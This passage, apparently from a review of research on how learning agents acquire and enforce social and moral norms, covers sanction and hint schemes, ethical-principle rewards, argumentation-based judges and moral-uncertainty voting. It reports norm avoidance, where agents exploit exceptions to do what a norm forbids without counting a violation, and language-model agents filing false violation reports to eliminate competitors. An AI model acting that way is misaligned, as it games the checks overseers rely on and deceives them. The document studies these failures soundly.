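GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it was told the norm, so its main difficulty was inferring it. Models improved their beliefs most after breaking the norm themselves, less after seeing another agent break it, and hardly at all after seeing others comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of another group. It saw 173 moves break this supposed rule without penalty, but revised the belief only after it was penalized itself. Human participants mostly reported learning by watching others, or equally from watching others and from their own experience.

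The reinforcement learning agents trained separately on each norm for a million steps, with a numerical penalty for every violation. One version completed all its tasks when there were no penalties for violations or collisions, but its task success fell to 10.7% with them. It seems to have learned that acting was risky but not which actions were safe.

Li and colleagues also trained a small language model to choose permissible actions and judge other agents' actions. Its success rate on norms it had not seen before rose from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour.

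### Whether conformity counts as moral learning

Agents using the Classifier Norm Model arguably learn more than how to avoid pain, because they learn from punishments they neither gave nor received and help uphold the resulting norm. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats the public role of punishment as essential, because everyone who observes or hears about a sanction learns what the group considers normative. An ordinary numerical punishment, by contrast, directly affects only its target.

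The agents learn in a simple way, but that does not settle the question either. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that much human enforcement is also very simple, in that people feel good when they see familiar behaviour and bad when they see unfamiliar behaviour, and become friendlier or less friendly as a result.

A stronger objection is that the same process will enforce almost any norm. In a blue group, an agent zaps someone who plants red because its classifier predicts a zap, which is also why it zaps a free rider.

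The agents' motives also differ from those many people associate with morality. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* draws on Bicchieri's view that people follow a social norm only if others who matter to them follow or approve of it, whereas moral norms are often thought to hold unconditionally. On this account, someone who sincerely endorses a norm wants both themselves and others to comply for its own sake. The Classifier Norm Model gives agents an internal reward for enforcing norms but not for complying with them, while Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents have an internal motive to comply with norms but not to enforce them.

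Köster and colleagues placed trained agents alone in an empty room with a single berry. The agents avoided taboo berries even though nobody could punish them, and those trained with both taboos avoided the harmless berry as well as the poisonous one. This does not show that their compliance was unconditional, because they were not learning during the test and so could not discover that the threat of punishment had gone.

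If behaving morally only means meeting a stated standard, then whether such agents have learned to do so depends on the standard. An all-blue group does well by the standard of doing what the group approves of, but badly by the standard of giving everyone as much as possible. Researchers therefore need to measure welfare separately from conformity, as Vinitsky and colleagues did using collective return.

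Even collective return includes only the rewards of agents in the game. Suppose delivery robots zapped any robot that delayed the others by taking the road instead of cutting through a resident's garden. A newcomer would learn to drive through the garden and to punish robots that didn't. Every robot might benefit from this norm, but the resident, who can't zap anyone, would not appear in the records.

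## Sanctions, messages and hints in a simulated pandemic

In the berry and cleaning games, agents could show disapproval only by zapping one another. People usually start with something milder, such as a complaint or a cold look. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) tests whether milder reactions help a group of agents adopt a norm. Its framework, Nest, combines an agent's task goals, a norm that the designers wrote and the reactions of its peers into a single reward, with no human feedback during training.

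### Three ways to object to a sick customer

Tzeng and colleagues explain the reactions with a story about Becka, who goes to a café with symptoms of COVID-19. Three people there object in different ways:

- Alice reports her, and Becka has to go into quarantine. This is a sanction.
- Charlie tells her that people who go out with symptoms have to quarantine. This is a message (the paper calls it a "tell"), which states the norm and the consequence of breaking it.
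- David acts coldly toward her. This is a hint, which conveys an attitude and leaves Becka to infer the reason.

A sanction changes Becka's situation, while a message or hint changes what she expects. Hints are also easier to misread, since David may have been cold for reasons unrelated to her.

In the simulation, 100 agents move between their homes, a park, a café and a vaccination clinic. An agent's goal may be to rest, hike, shop or get vaccinated. The designers' norm forbids infected agents from being in public places, including the clinic, and healthy agents enforce it. Agents can also learn from the reactions they see aimed at others in the same place.

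The chance of infection is 80%, and vaccination is 50% effective. Staying at home improves an infected agent's chances of recovery. Agents judge one another's health by appearance, but a healthy agent looks ill 20% of the time, and a mildly ill one looks healthy 30% of the time.

### Turning a cold look into a number

The agents learn by Q-learning from these rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
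| Dying | −2 |
| Receiving a sanction (forced quarantine) | −1 |
| Achieving or missing a goal | +1 or −1 |
| The agent's own reaction to keeping or breaking the norm | +0.5 or −0.5 |
| Other agents' reaction to its keeping or breaking the norm | +0.5 or −0.5 |

The agent's own reaction represents pleasure or guilt. Messages and hints add a further reward, F, because they warn of a possible sanction:

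F = γκΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Here s and a are the current state and action, and s′ and a′ are the next ones. Φ (phi) is the value of the sanction the agent has been warned about, and κ (kappa) is how likely the agent thinks that sanction is. Tzeng and colleagues set κ at 0.5 for a message and 0.3 for a hint, so each counts for that fraction of a sanction.

The formula resembles the remedy for the virtual dogs that gained reward by walking in circles. In that remedy, the extra rewards cancel over any complete loop, but here they do not, because κ multiplies only one of the two terms. Suppose Φ is −1 for an infected agent in the café and 0 at home. With γ at 0.9, a hint would subtract 0.27 from the agent's reward when it entered the café and add 1 when it went home. As printed, the formula would therefore reward infected agents for going out and coming back. The agents in the experiment learned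 to stay at home, so the program may calculate F differently.

### A choice between the café and home

The researchers compared five kinds of society. In one, agents sent no social signals and pursued only their goals. In the other four, agents could force one another into quarantine. One of these used penalties alone, and the others added messages, expressed emotions or hints. Agents in the societies with emotions or hints also reacted to their own conduct.

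As an illustration, suppose an agent with mild symptoms wants to go shopping at the café. It expects a 50% chance of quarantine there, which is the probability Tzeng and colleagues set for punishing mild symptoms. In the societies with milder signals, it also expects one such signal from a healthy agent. Using the simple percentages for messages and hints, its immediate rewards are:

| Society | Café | Home |
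|---|---|---|
| No social signals | 1 | −1 |
| Penalties only | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | −1 |
| Penalties and messages | 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | −1 |
| Penalties and emotions | 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5 | −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Penalties and hints | 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.3 = −0.8 | −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 |

Home is the better choice only in the society with hints. A hint there includes both another agent's disapproval (−0.5) and the warning of a sanction (−0.3). Its total weight against the agent is therefore 0.8, compared with 0.5 for a message, even though a hint is supposedly the softer signal.

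Agents in the simulation also take later rewards into account. Quarantine keeps an agent at home for several steps, whatever its goals, and an infection can end in death. These risks can make staying at home worthwhile even when going to the café brings higher immediate rewards.

### Hints, isolation and vaccination

Each simulation began with 30 infected agents and lasted 2,000 steps. Tzeng and colleagues trained the agents for 100,000 steps and averaged the results over 20 runs. Once the societies had stabilised, the results were:

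| | No social signals | Penalties only | Messages | Emotions | Hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 46.31% | 77.60% | 76.27% | 67.11% | 97.54% |
| Dead | 41.01% | 19.75% | 20.78% | 29.10% | 2.08% |
| Vaccinated | 82.41% | 36.72% | 35.33% | 32.69% | 93.57% |
| Infected agents staying at home | 61% | 96% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Goal satisfaction | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

The society with hints did best on every measure, and the differences from the other societies were statistically significant. Its agents also achieved their goals more often, even though the isolation norm sometimes kept them from going where they wanted. Tzeng and colleagues say that a norm has emerged when at least 90% of agents behave the same way. By this standard, every society with social signals adopted isolation, and the one with hints did so fastest.

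Compared with penalties alone, hints raised isolation only from 96% to 99%, but vaccination from about 37% to 94%. The society without signals had widespread vaccination but little isolation, and those with penalties, messages or emotions had the reverse. Only the society with hints had widespread vaccination and isolation, which probably explains much of its health advantage.

This result is strange because agents received hints that infected agents should stay out of public places, but none about vaccination. Tzeng and colleagues suggest that agents learned that vaccination maximised their payoff, but this does not explain why agents that received penalties or messages failed to learn it. Penalties could have discouraged healthy agents from visiting the clinic, since some looked ill and risked quarantine there, but agents in the society with hints faced the same risk.

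### Whether the comparison isolates hints

An agent that receives more signals has more to learn from, so Tzeng and colleagues tried to balance the amount of information across the four societies with signals. In each, agents sent no signal at 62% of opportunities to communicate. In the society with only sanctions, agents sent sanctions at the other 38%. In the other three societies, they sent sanctions at 20% of opportunities and messages, emotions or hints at 18%.

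This balances the number of signals but not their strength. If each signal has the weight used in the illustration, the average weight per opportunity is 0.38 with penalties alone, 0.29 with messages or emotions, and about 0.34 with hints. Hints did better than penalties despite a lower average weight, so stronger signals from peers cannot explain the advantage. But the agents that received hints also had rewards for their own guilt and pleasure, unlike those with only penalties or messages.

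The closest comparison is between hints and emotions, because Tzeng and colleagues describe the society with emotions as Nest without the shaping reward. Adding that reward raised the healthy share from 67% to 98%, which is good evidence that the warning mattered in this simulation. It is weaker evidence that hints work better than messages, because no society combined messages with emotional reactions. Agents in such a society might have benefited just as much from an explicit warning.

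Emotions without the warning did worse than penalties alone, with more deaths and fewer healthy agents. The benefit of hints thus seems to depend on combining an immediate reaction with an expected sanction. According to the paper's discussion, emotions led to better compliance than penalties or messages, but its table of results does not support this.

The agents also shared one policy's parameters, which made learning more efficient but may have exaggerated small differences between societies. If a slightly larger reward makes vaccination the best choice, a whole population can switch at once, much as the Pac-Man agent stopped eating ghosts when λ rose slightly. Tzeng and colleagues chose the weights by experiment and report that the trends persisted when they changed the parameters.

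### Peers who agree and tell the truth

All communication in Nest is honest, and all the peers enforce the same norm, which the designers supplied. In the berry game, by contrast, the agents' own zaps determined which colour became the norm. An infected Nest agent may want to go shopping when the norm requires it to stay at home, but its peers never urge it to break the norm. The experiment therefore tests conflicts between the task and the norm, but not conflicts between the designers and the peers or among the peers.

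Because healthy agents sometimes look ill, even honest peers can send them hints and sanctions for conduct that the norm permits. If peers enforced different norms, the reward would simply add up their reactions, so one agent's approval and another's disapproval, each worth 0.5, would cancel out and have the same effect as silence.

It is also risky to assume that competing agents are honest. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found that some language-model agents filed false reports of violations to get their competitors removed.

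In a later framework, the Nest researchers let an agent that breaks a norm give its reasons to an observer with different values (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, 2024). For example, Bella can tell a colleague that she is not wearing a mask because there is no risk of infection. The observer updates its beliefs and accepts her reason if it would have made the same choice in her place. The researchers report that sharing reasons chosen to fit both agents' values resolved more conflicts.

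This helps when agents disagree because one of them lacks information, but less when the observer knows all the facts and still objects. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, treat detecting and correcting mismatches between members' values and a society's norms as an open challenge.

### Agents that sanction themselves

The guilt in Nest depends on a norm that the designers chose. An agent could instead judge its actions by general ethical principles, which is the approach Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, took with a method called PriENE. After each action, a PriENE agent compares everyone's well-being before and after, using three principles:

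- Utilitarianism: did the total rise?
- Maximin: did the worst-off agent's well-being rise?
- Egalitarianism: did individuals move closer to the average?

Each principle produces a positive, negative or neutral sanction that affects only the agent. The agent averages the three sanctions and adds the result to its task reward, which represents egoism, the pursuit of its own interests. Since no other agent reacts, these sanctions are rewards written by the designer, even though they concern its peers' welfare.

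Suppose an action changes the well-being of three agents from 10, 6 and 2 to 13, 6 and 1. The total rises from 18 to 20, but the worst-off agent loses and inequality increases. If the first change earns a sanction of +0.4 and the other two earn −0.4 each, the average is (0.4 − 0.4 − 0.4) / 3, or about −0.13. With a task reward of 0.8, the agent would still receive about 0.67, so it would have little reason to stop. The sanctions would be the same if the worst-off agent fell to 0, because they depend only on the direction of each change.

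Woodgate and Ajmeri mention other ways to combine the principles, such as imposing a negative sanction whenever any principle is violated. That would raise the penalty in this example to 0.4. *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Woodgate, 2025) leaves open which method suits which situation.

To test PriENE, Woodgate and Ajmeri used a game in which each agent can collect berries of only one colour. Some colours are more plentiful, but agents can throw berries to one another. Each of the 1,000 episodes lasted until all the agents had died or 200 steps had passed. The average results were:

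| Society | Total berries | Fewest berries | Most berries | Inequality (0 is equal) | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoism | 69.12 | 2.06 | 35.48 | 0.43 | 95.08 |
| Utilitarianism | 77.14 | 1.96 | 42.90 | 0.48 | 100.55 |
| Maximin | 79.51 | 2.09 | 37.95 | 0.42 | 106.20 |
| Egalitarianism | 65.82 | 3.23 | 29.28 | 0.38 | 94.83 |
| PriENE | 78.64 | 2.81 | 35.00 | 0.37 | 106.85 |

"Fewest" and "most" refer to the agents with the lowest and highest totals in each society. PriENE ranked first or second on every measure except the most berries, where a high figure may just mean one agent kept a lot for itself. Rewarding an agent for improving a quantity at each step evidently doesn't guarantee the best long-run result for that quantity, since utilitarian agents did not produce the highest total and maximin agents did not produce the highest minimum.

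Woodgate and Ajmeri call these results preliminary and report no significance tests, so PriENE's lead over egalitarianism in equality (0.37 against 0.38) could be due to chance.

An earlier study of maximin alone shows how hard it is to fairly compare agents with different rewards. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2024), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, gave agents a reward of 0.4 for improving the lowest well-being in the group and −0.4 for passing up a chance to do so. To offset this extra reward, they gave these agents 0.8 for finding or eating a berry, compared with 1 for ordinary agents. When each agent had its own allotment, inequality in well-being fell from 0.20 to 0.10, and the lowest well-being rose from 7.18 to 10.82.

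Nest has no such adjustment for its extra rewards, but the adjustment may itself account for some of the improvement. Both kinds of agent got 0.5 for throwing a berry to another, so the lower reward for eating made sharing relatively more attractive.

PriENE agents also need information about how well every other agent is doing, which would be difficult to get outside a small simulation. Every agent in a society applied the same principles, so utilitarian agents never interacted with egalitarian ones. Woodgate and Ajmeri leave mixed societies to future work.

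## Panels of artificial moral judges

A PriENE agent applies three ethical principles to its own actions and averages the results. Other researchers build a separate program for each value, stakeholder or moral theory to judge the agent from outside. An engineer can then see which judge objected and why. The designer still has to decide how to handle disagreements between judges. Researchers have tried adding up the judges' scores, ranking them and holding a vote.

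### One judge for each value

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describes AJAR (A Judging Agents-based RL-framework), which he had developed earlier with colleagues. Each judge in AJAR is responsible for one moral value and consists of a set of human-readable symbolic arguments and a record of which arguments defeat which others. For the value of environmental sustainability, "low gas emissions" counts in favour of the agent's action and "high gas emissions" counts against it. A third argument, "not often activated", favours neither side but defeats "high gas emissions".

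After each action, the judge selects the arguments that fit the new situation and works out which of them survive. An argument survives if nothing attacks it, or if other surviving arguments defeat everything that does. One formula that Alcaraz gives for the judge's score is

score = surviving arguments in favour / (surviving arguments in favour + surviving arguments against)

If no argument survives on either side, the score is 0.5. With two arguments in favour and one against, it is 0.67. If "not often activated" defeats the opposing argument, the score rises to 1.

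The formula counts arguments without weighing them, so a single trivial point in the agent's favour earns a perfect score if nothing opposes it. A designer who rewrote the one complaint as three narrower ones would lower the score from 0.67 to 0.4 without adding facts. AJAR allows other formulas, so this is a weakness of the example more than of the framework.

Another function combines the judges' scores with the task reward into one number, from which the agent learns. Alcaraz calls this step "largely arbitrary". If a judge scored the road 1 and the garden 0, the delivery robot would keep to the road only if the designer multiplied the judge's score by more than 4. The designer couldn't work out the right multiplier from the judge's arguments.

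The designers choose the values, write the arguments and pick both formulas. They also give each value only one judge, so no other judge for that value can challenge that judge's assessment of the situation. Alcaraz accepts that ethics may involve compromises between a value and a task, but he thinks a norm is an obligation that no reward should outweigh, however large.

### Arguing over whether a norm applies

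In Alcaraz's own system, π-NoCCHIO, the judges have a narrower job. They represent stakeholders, such as a taxi company and the police, and decide only whether a norm applies in the current situation. Each stakeholder's set of rules and arguments, which Alcaraz calls an avatar, stands in for the real stakeholder, who could not debate every move of a self-driving taxi.

One of his norms forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's avatar supplies the argument that taxis are an exception because they have to let customers in and out, and another that cancels the exception when the taxi is out of service. The police avatar's arguments cancel it if there is a parking space nearby or the road is fast. The program pools these arguments and works out which survive, as an AJAR judge does. If a taxi in service stops next to a half-empty car park, the parking argument defeats the taxi exception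 and the norm applies again. A majority vote between the company and the police could have missed this, because neither would have had to respond to what the other knew.

When two arguments attack each other, the program uses a fixed ranking of the stakeholders. If the ranking does not settle the dispute, the program treats the norm as not applying, which leaves the agent free to act. A more cautious designer might prefer the opposite default, at least for norms that protect people from injury.

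The judging program returns −1 for each applicable norm the agent broke and 0 for every other norm. The simplest version adds these scores, so two parking offences count twice as much as one collision. Designers can instead weight or rank the norms.

The agent needs the avatars only while it is learning. Alcaraz suggests removing them before deployment to avoid revealing a company's private reasons, and reconnecting them if investigators need to know which norms applied at the time of an accident.

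### Compliance first, with a margin for error

A π-NoCCHIO agent learns two Q-values for each action. Q_R is the task reward it expects, and Q_V is the number of violations it expects, written as a negative number. Alcaraz gives this example of a taxi that sees a customer at the roadside in a city with a speed limit of 50 km/h and a parking space nearby:

| Action | Q_R | Q_V |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
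| Drive to the parking space at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive there at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive there at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

The agent first keeps the actions with the highest Q_V, which are the two legal speeds, and then chooses the one with the higher reward, 50 km/h. It would make the same choice even if stopping on the road earned a million points. If every action leads to some violation, it takes one that leads to the fewest.

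This lexicographic rule can be too strict. Suppose that action A carries no risk of a violation and earns 10, while action C has an expected violation count of 0.2 and earns 15. The agent will always choose A. It will do so even if the true difference is zero and the 0.2 is an error left over from training. Alcaraz therefore proposes δ-lexicographic selection, which keeps every action whose Q_V is at least

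highest available Q_V − δ

The designer sets δ (delta). At 0.3, both A and C pass the test, and the agent chooses C because its reward is higher. An action B that earned 20 but was certain to cause one violation would still fail.

Within the margin, the norm has no influence. The agent would choose C over A even if C earned only 10.1, accepting a 20% chance of breaking a norm for a gain of 0.1. The rule also applies the margin again at each step, so small allowances could add up over a long journey.

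### Four versions of a taxi's world

Alcaraz tested the strict rule and the δ version on a 10-by-10 grid. A taxi earned 100 points for collecting a passenger and delivering them to a building, and lost 1 point for each step, or 0.5 if it drove fast. Three norms forbade going on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. One passenger waited on the road and the other at a parking spot, where stopping was legal but incurred a 5-point penalty for the delay. Each agent trained for 2 million steps, and Alcaraz then observed its behaviour in a separate run.

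In the basic version, Taxi-A, the agent broke no norms and scored 77 of the 79 points possible without a violation. It lost two points because it could observe the time only in blocks of five steps, so it could not tell exactly when morning would end and its exception as a working taxi would begin.

Taxi-B removed the penalty for waiting before a pickup and added 50 points for collecting a passenger. The agents first discovered the profitable passenger on the road, then learned to avoid the violation of picking that passenger up. Their average reward fell until they found the legal passenger. They ended with the best possible score, 140.5, and no violations.

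In Taxi-C, a simulated human operator had a 10% chance of enforcing the speed limit even when the avatars' arguments would have lifted it. Alcaraz reports that the agent complied with these interventions. Taxi-D offered a tempting shortcut over one square of pavement. With δ at 1, the agent took it, earning more at the cost of one violation, while the strict agent did not. (The thesis has the strict agent staying "on the pavement", evidently a slip for the road.)

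The experiments show that an agent can learn norms with exceptions, and exceptions to those exceptions, from a signal of −1 or 0. They don't show that ranking works better than a weighted sum, because Alcaraz did not test an agent trained on a weighted sum in the same world. He also wrote the norms and both avatars himself. No taxi company or police force took part, so the tests do not show whether real stakeholders would recognise their views in an avatar or agree to be ranked.

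### How an agent can escape a norm without breaking it

The agent got a perfect score in Taxi-B by exploiting a loophole in the avatars' rules. The rules allowed a taxi to speed if it was late, which they defined as having a passenger on board in the evening. Waiting before the pickup no longer carried a penalty, so the agent waited for evening and then drove fast. It committed no violations, so a researcher who counted only violations would have found nothing wrong.

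Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns because dog owners were allowed outside. In another example, Neufeld and colleagues trained a Pac-Man agent that could eat a ghost only in self-defence, when an orange ghost was next to it. Eating ghosts earned points, so the agent had a reason to approach orange ghosts.

In Alcaraz's terms, an exception "defeats" a norm. An agent that then does what the norm forbids is avoiding the norm unless it has one of two excuses:

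- Something outside the agent's control defeated the norm, and the agent had no compliant way to reach its goal.
- The agent defeated the norm itself while pursuing another legitimate goal by compliant means, and it had no compliant way to reach that goal without defeating the norm.

The definition as printed requires both excuses, but either is enough in Alcaraz's tests. An agent counts as responsible for defeating a norm if another available action would have made the defeat less likely.

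He tested the idea on six small decision problems:

| Situation | Expected conduct |
|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks the road and there is no detour | Drive on the pavement |
| An obstacle blocks the road and there is a longer detour | Take the detour |
| An energy agent may buy from the national grid only if it has drawn less than it needs from a shared pool | Draw the full amount and don't buy |
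| The same agent draws less because it is sharing energy with its neighbours | Share, then buy |
| A tram may speed only when it is late, and could make itself late by waiting for extra passengers | Leave on time |
| The tram is at a busy stop, where serving more passengers is a goal in itself | Wait, then shorten the next stop instead of speeding |

An agent that only maximised reward behaved as expected in one of the six cases. Under Alcaraz's simplest remedy, Lex, the agent first minimises violations, then minimises non-compliance with any norm it is responsible for defeating, and only then maximises reward. Lex worked in four cases. It failed when an obstacle left a compliant detour, because the agent was free to use an exception it had not caused.

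The second remedy, Lex-C, places two additional objectives ahead of reward: reaching as many goals as possible and complying with norms even when an exception applies. It worked in five of the six cases but stopped the generous energy agent from buying. Lex-O, which also excuses an agent that defeated a norm while pursuing a legitimate goal, worked in all six.

Alcaraz decided what the right answers were, and the problems had only a few states and no randomness, so a perfect result is weak evidence about larger environments. Lex-C and Lex-O also need the designer to list the agent's goals, and the results depend heavily on that list. Waiting for extra passengers counts as avoidance in the fifth case but is acceptable in the sixth, where the designer has made serving the busy stop a goal. A tram company that listed "carry more passengers" as a goal everywhere could make a lot more waiting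 acceptable.

The remedies cover only one agent at a time. Alcaraz points out that two agents could each defeat the norm that restricts the other, and neither would count as responsible for its own exception.

### Moral theories with a share of the vote

Ranking settles a conflict between norms and reward, but ranking two moral theories is harder to justify when nobody is sure which is right. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) lets such theories share control of an agent. Its examples use utilitarianism, which judges an action by the total well-being it produces, and deontology, which judges it by whether it follows moral rules. Each theory has a credence, which is how strongly the agent or its designer believes in it, and the credences add up to 1. Each theory also gives every action a score. The agent has no separate task reward, so the only conflict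 is between the theories.

The obvious method is to multiply each theory's scores by its credence and add the results. This requires a shared scale, but there is no conversion rate for working out how many broken promises are as bad as one death.

Ecoffet and Lehman start from the principle of proportional say, which holds that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the size of the numbers it uses to score actions. In Nash voting, they train a separate program to vote on behalf of each theory. Every program gets the same budget for an episode, and at each step it can spend any part of that budget on votes for or against each available action. The system multiplies each program's votes by its theory's credence, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no participant can do better by changing strategy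 alone.

They tested it on versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent switches it to another track, where it will hit one person. Utilitarianism scores switching at −1 and doing nothing at −X. Deontology counts only harm the agent causes, so it scores switching at −1 and doing nothing at 0.

Under Nash voting, X did not affect whether the agent switched, although one would expect a larger X to lower the credence in utilitarianism needed to switch. The theory with the higher credence always won because both programs used all their votes on this one decision, whatever the stakes. When an episode contained two trolley problems and the programs did not know how many people the second would involve, they saved votes if the first was minor, so the result depended partly on the stakes.

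Nash voting also failed to compromise. In another version, the agent could push a large man onto the track to stop the trolley, or switch it toward two people:

| Theory | Push the man | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

When X is large, switching is nearly the best option for utilitarianism, and it avoids the worst option for deontology. Yet apart from minor artefacts, the agent always pushed the man or did nothing, because the program with slightly more voting power could impose its favourite. The agent sometimes switched when the programs had trained against opponents whose preferences they did not know in advance, which suggests that tactical voting was part of the problem. Training was also often unstable. Ecoffet and Lehman raise the untested possibility that a program could exhaust its rival's budget by creating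 crises for it.

### How an unused option can change the result

Variance voting removes the tactics by calculating each vote directly from the theory's Q-values:

vote for action a = credence × (Q(s, a) − average Q in state s) / σ

Here σ (sigma) is the typical spread of the theory's Q-values, calculated as the square root of their average variance across the states the agent encounters. Dividing by σ removes the unit of measurement. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by a million would also multiply σ by a million, so its votes would stay the same.

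Averaging over many states keeps the method sensitive to the stakes. Suppose that the agent faces only two trolley problems, equally often, with X at 2 and at 10. For utilitarianism, the gap between switching and doing nothing is 1 in the first and 9 in the second, which gives a σ of about 3.2. For deontology, the gap is 1 in both and σ is 0.5. Dividing each gap by σ gives the strength of each theory's preference before credence:

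| Situation | Utilitarian preference for switching | Deontological preference for doing nothing | Result with equal credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 2 | 0.31 | 2.00 | Do nothing |
| X = 10 | 2.81 | 2.00 | Switch |
| X = 10, with a "doomsday" option in both problems | 0.06 | 0.22 | Do nothing |

In Ecoffet and Lehman's tests, variance voting responded to the stakes in the same way, and it led the agent to switch in the problem with the large man when the credences were similar.

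The last row illustrates the main flaw of variance voting. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that would harm a great many people, which utilitarianism scored at −300 and deontology at −10. Neither theory would choose it, but it greatly increased the spread of the utilitarian scores, which shrank the utilitarian vote on everything else. In the illustration, the credence that utilitarianism needs to win when X is 10 rises from 42% to 78%. The tests showed a similar shift toward doing nothing. A designer could delete an option that every theory rejects, but Ecoffet and Lehman note that this fix does not obviously extend to more complicated cases. The doomsday action did not affect Nash voting.

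A perfect method is unlikely to be found, because the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any voting system that does not use chance must let a single voter decide everything if it meets two modest requirements. The first is that if every theory ranks one action above another, the agent should not choose the lower-ranked one. The second is that adding an option the agent does not choose should not change which of the others it picks. Variance voting meets the first requirement but violates the second. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting violates the first and meets the second, though they have not proved it.

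Ecoffet and Lehman chose the two theories and wrote the scores themselves. They suggest that the credences could come from the designer's own beliefs, to represent doubt about which theory is right, or from a survey of stakeholders, to represent disagreement between people. They also leave open whether the theories are truly incomparable. A common scale may exist but be hard to find, in which case researchers could try to infer it from people's judgements about what an uncertain agent should do.

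### Credences that depend on the situation

Surveys use simplified cases, and people's answers may not suit the place where a robot ends up working. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) imagine FROBO, a small firefighting robot that can save only one of two rooms in a burning hospital. One room contains an unconscious patient, and the other contains insulin that dozens of diabetics will need if a military blockade continues.

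FROBO's single moral rule is to fight fires where someone is in immediate danger, which favours saving the patient. A utilitarian calculation favours saving the insulin, but only if FROBO is right about the blockade, and it lacks the time and computing power to make a reliable forecast. Szabo and Modgil argue that it should therefore place less credence in utilitarianism when judging the insulin room. It can keep its original credence for the patient's room, where the consequences are easy to predict.

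They discuss four features of a situation that could change a credence: limited time or computing power, uncertainty about distant consequences, novelty, and whether an action goes beyond duty. Novelty counts against rules because a rule may not have been meant for the new case. A ban on vehicles in a park, for example, was never meant to keep out an ambulance.

Giving each action its own credences has an odd result. Even if every theory prefers one action, the agent may choose another. Suppose that a utilitarian judge scores the road 10 and the garden 8, and a rule-based judge scores them 2 and 1, so both prefer the road. Traffic makes the consequences of taking the road hard to predict, so the utilitarian credence is 0.1 for the road and 0.5 for the garden:

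- road = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8
- garden = 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5

The robot goes through the garden. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods, including the simple credence-weighted sum, can produce such reversals. They regard this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. They also see it as a sign that methods that ignore context are too limited.

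The example also suggests a less favourable explanation. Subtracting 10 from both utilitarian scores leaves that theory's preferences unchanged, but the totals become 1.8 for the road and −0.5 for the garden, so the robot takes the road. Such a shift can change the choice only when credences differ between actions, so the zero point of each theory's scale now matters as well as its unit. Lowering confidence in a theory penalises an action the theory scored above zero and helps one it scored below zero, even if the theory has only become less reliable.

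Someone also has to decide how much each feature should reduce a credence. Szabo and Modgil use 0.1 as an example of a small value for the effect of FROBO's limited resources on the utilitarian view of the insulin room. A survey of moral opinion would not supply that number.

### People who settle the conflict

The formulas above all resolve disagreements without consulting anyone as they arise. Alcaraz describes an alternative by Chaput, who combined AJAR's judges with a program called LAJIMA (Learning Agent Judging with Interactive Moral Advice). The program sorts ethical dilemmas into categories, asks the user what to do when a dilemma fits no familiar category, and learns the user's preferences from the answers. Users can also state how well the agent must satisfy each value, without rewriting the judges' arguments.

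If the user chooses the trade-off, the designer doesn't have to fix one for everybody, but the choice then depends on who counts as the user. The owner of a delivery robot might prefer that it cross a resident's garden whenever a parcel is late, and nobody would ask the resident. How situations are categorised also matters, since an answer about a late pizza should not carry over to a late delivery of insulin.

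In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) want the agent to learn why it should have acted differently. Their robot delivers parcels across a narrow bridge. People sometimes fall into the water, or the robot knocks them in by pushing past, and they drown if nobody helps them. A "moral judge" objects when the robot fails in a duty. If the robot ignores a drowning person, the judge tells it that it should have rescued them because they were drowning. The robot then adds a rule that links this fact to a duty to rescue.

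Before each move, the system collects the rules that fit the situation, works out what they require and removes every action that violates those requirements. The robot uses what it has learned from task rewards to choose among the remaining actions. If someone is drowning while another person blocks the bridge, the duty to rescue conflicts with the duty to wait, and the robot follows whichever rule it has learned to rank higher. If its rules don't settle the conflict, it picks one of the consistent sets of duties at random, and a later correction can teach it which rule takes priority.

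Baum and colleagues left testing to future work. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a first version and reports that the agent learned its duties from corrections and acted on them, although the tests also exposed limitations. The judge was another program that followed its own rules. The tests are therefore evidence that the agent can learn from consistent corrections, but provide little evidence of how it would handle human judges who contradict one another.

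The learned rules are easy to read but coarse. Dargasz considers it arguably sound for the robot to push one person off the bridge to save another if it has learned that rescue comes first. Many people would want to know how likely the rescue was to succeed and whether the person pushed would survive. The rules don't include this information, and Dargasz discusses their neglect of consequences and probabilities as a criticism of the approach.

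She describes the judge as a designated moral authority, such as a group of the system's stakeholders. The group would have to resolve its disagreements before sending the robot a correction, but the design does not specify how. Baum and colleagues distinguish an action justified by the reasons an agent has from one justified by the reasons that actually exist. If the judge had taught the robot that meeting a deadline matters more than rescuing drowning people, driving on across the bridge would be justified only in the first sense.

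## Language models trained on game payoffs and moral rewards

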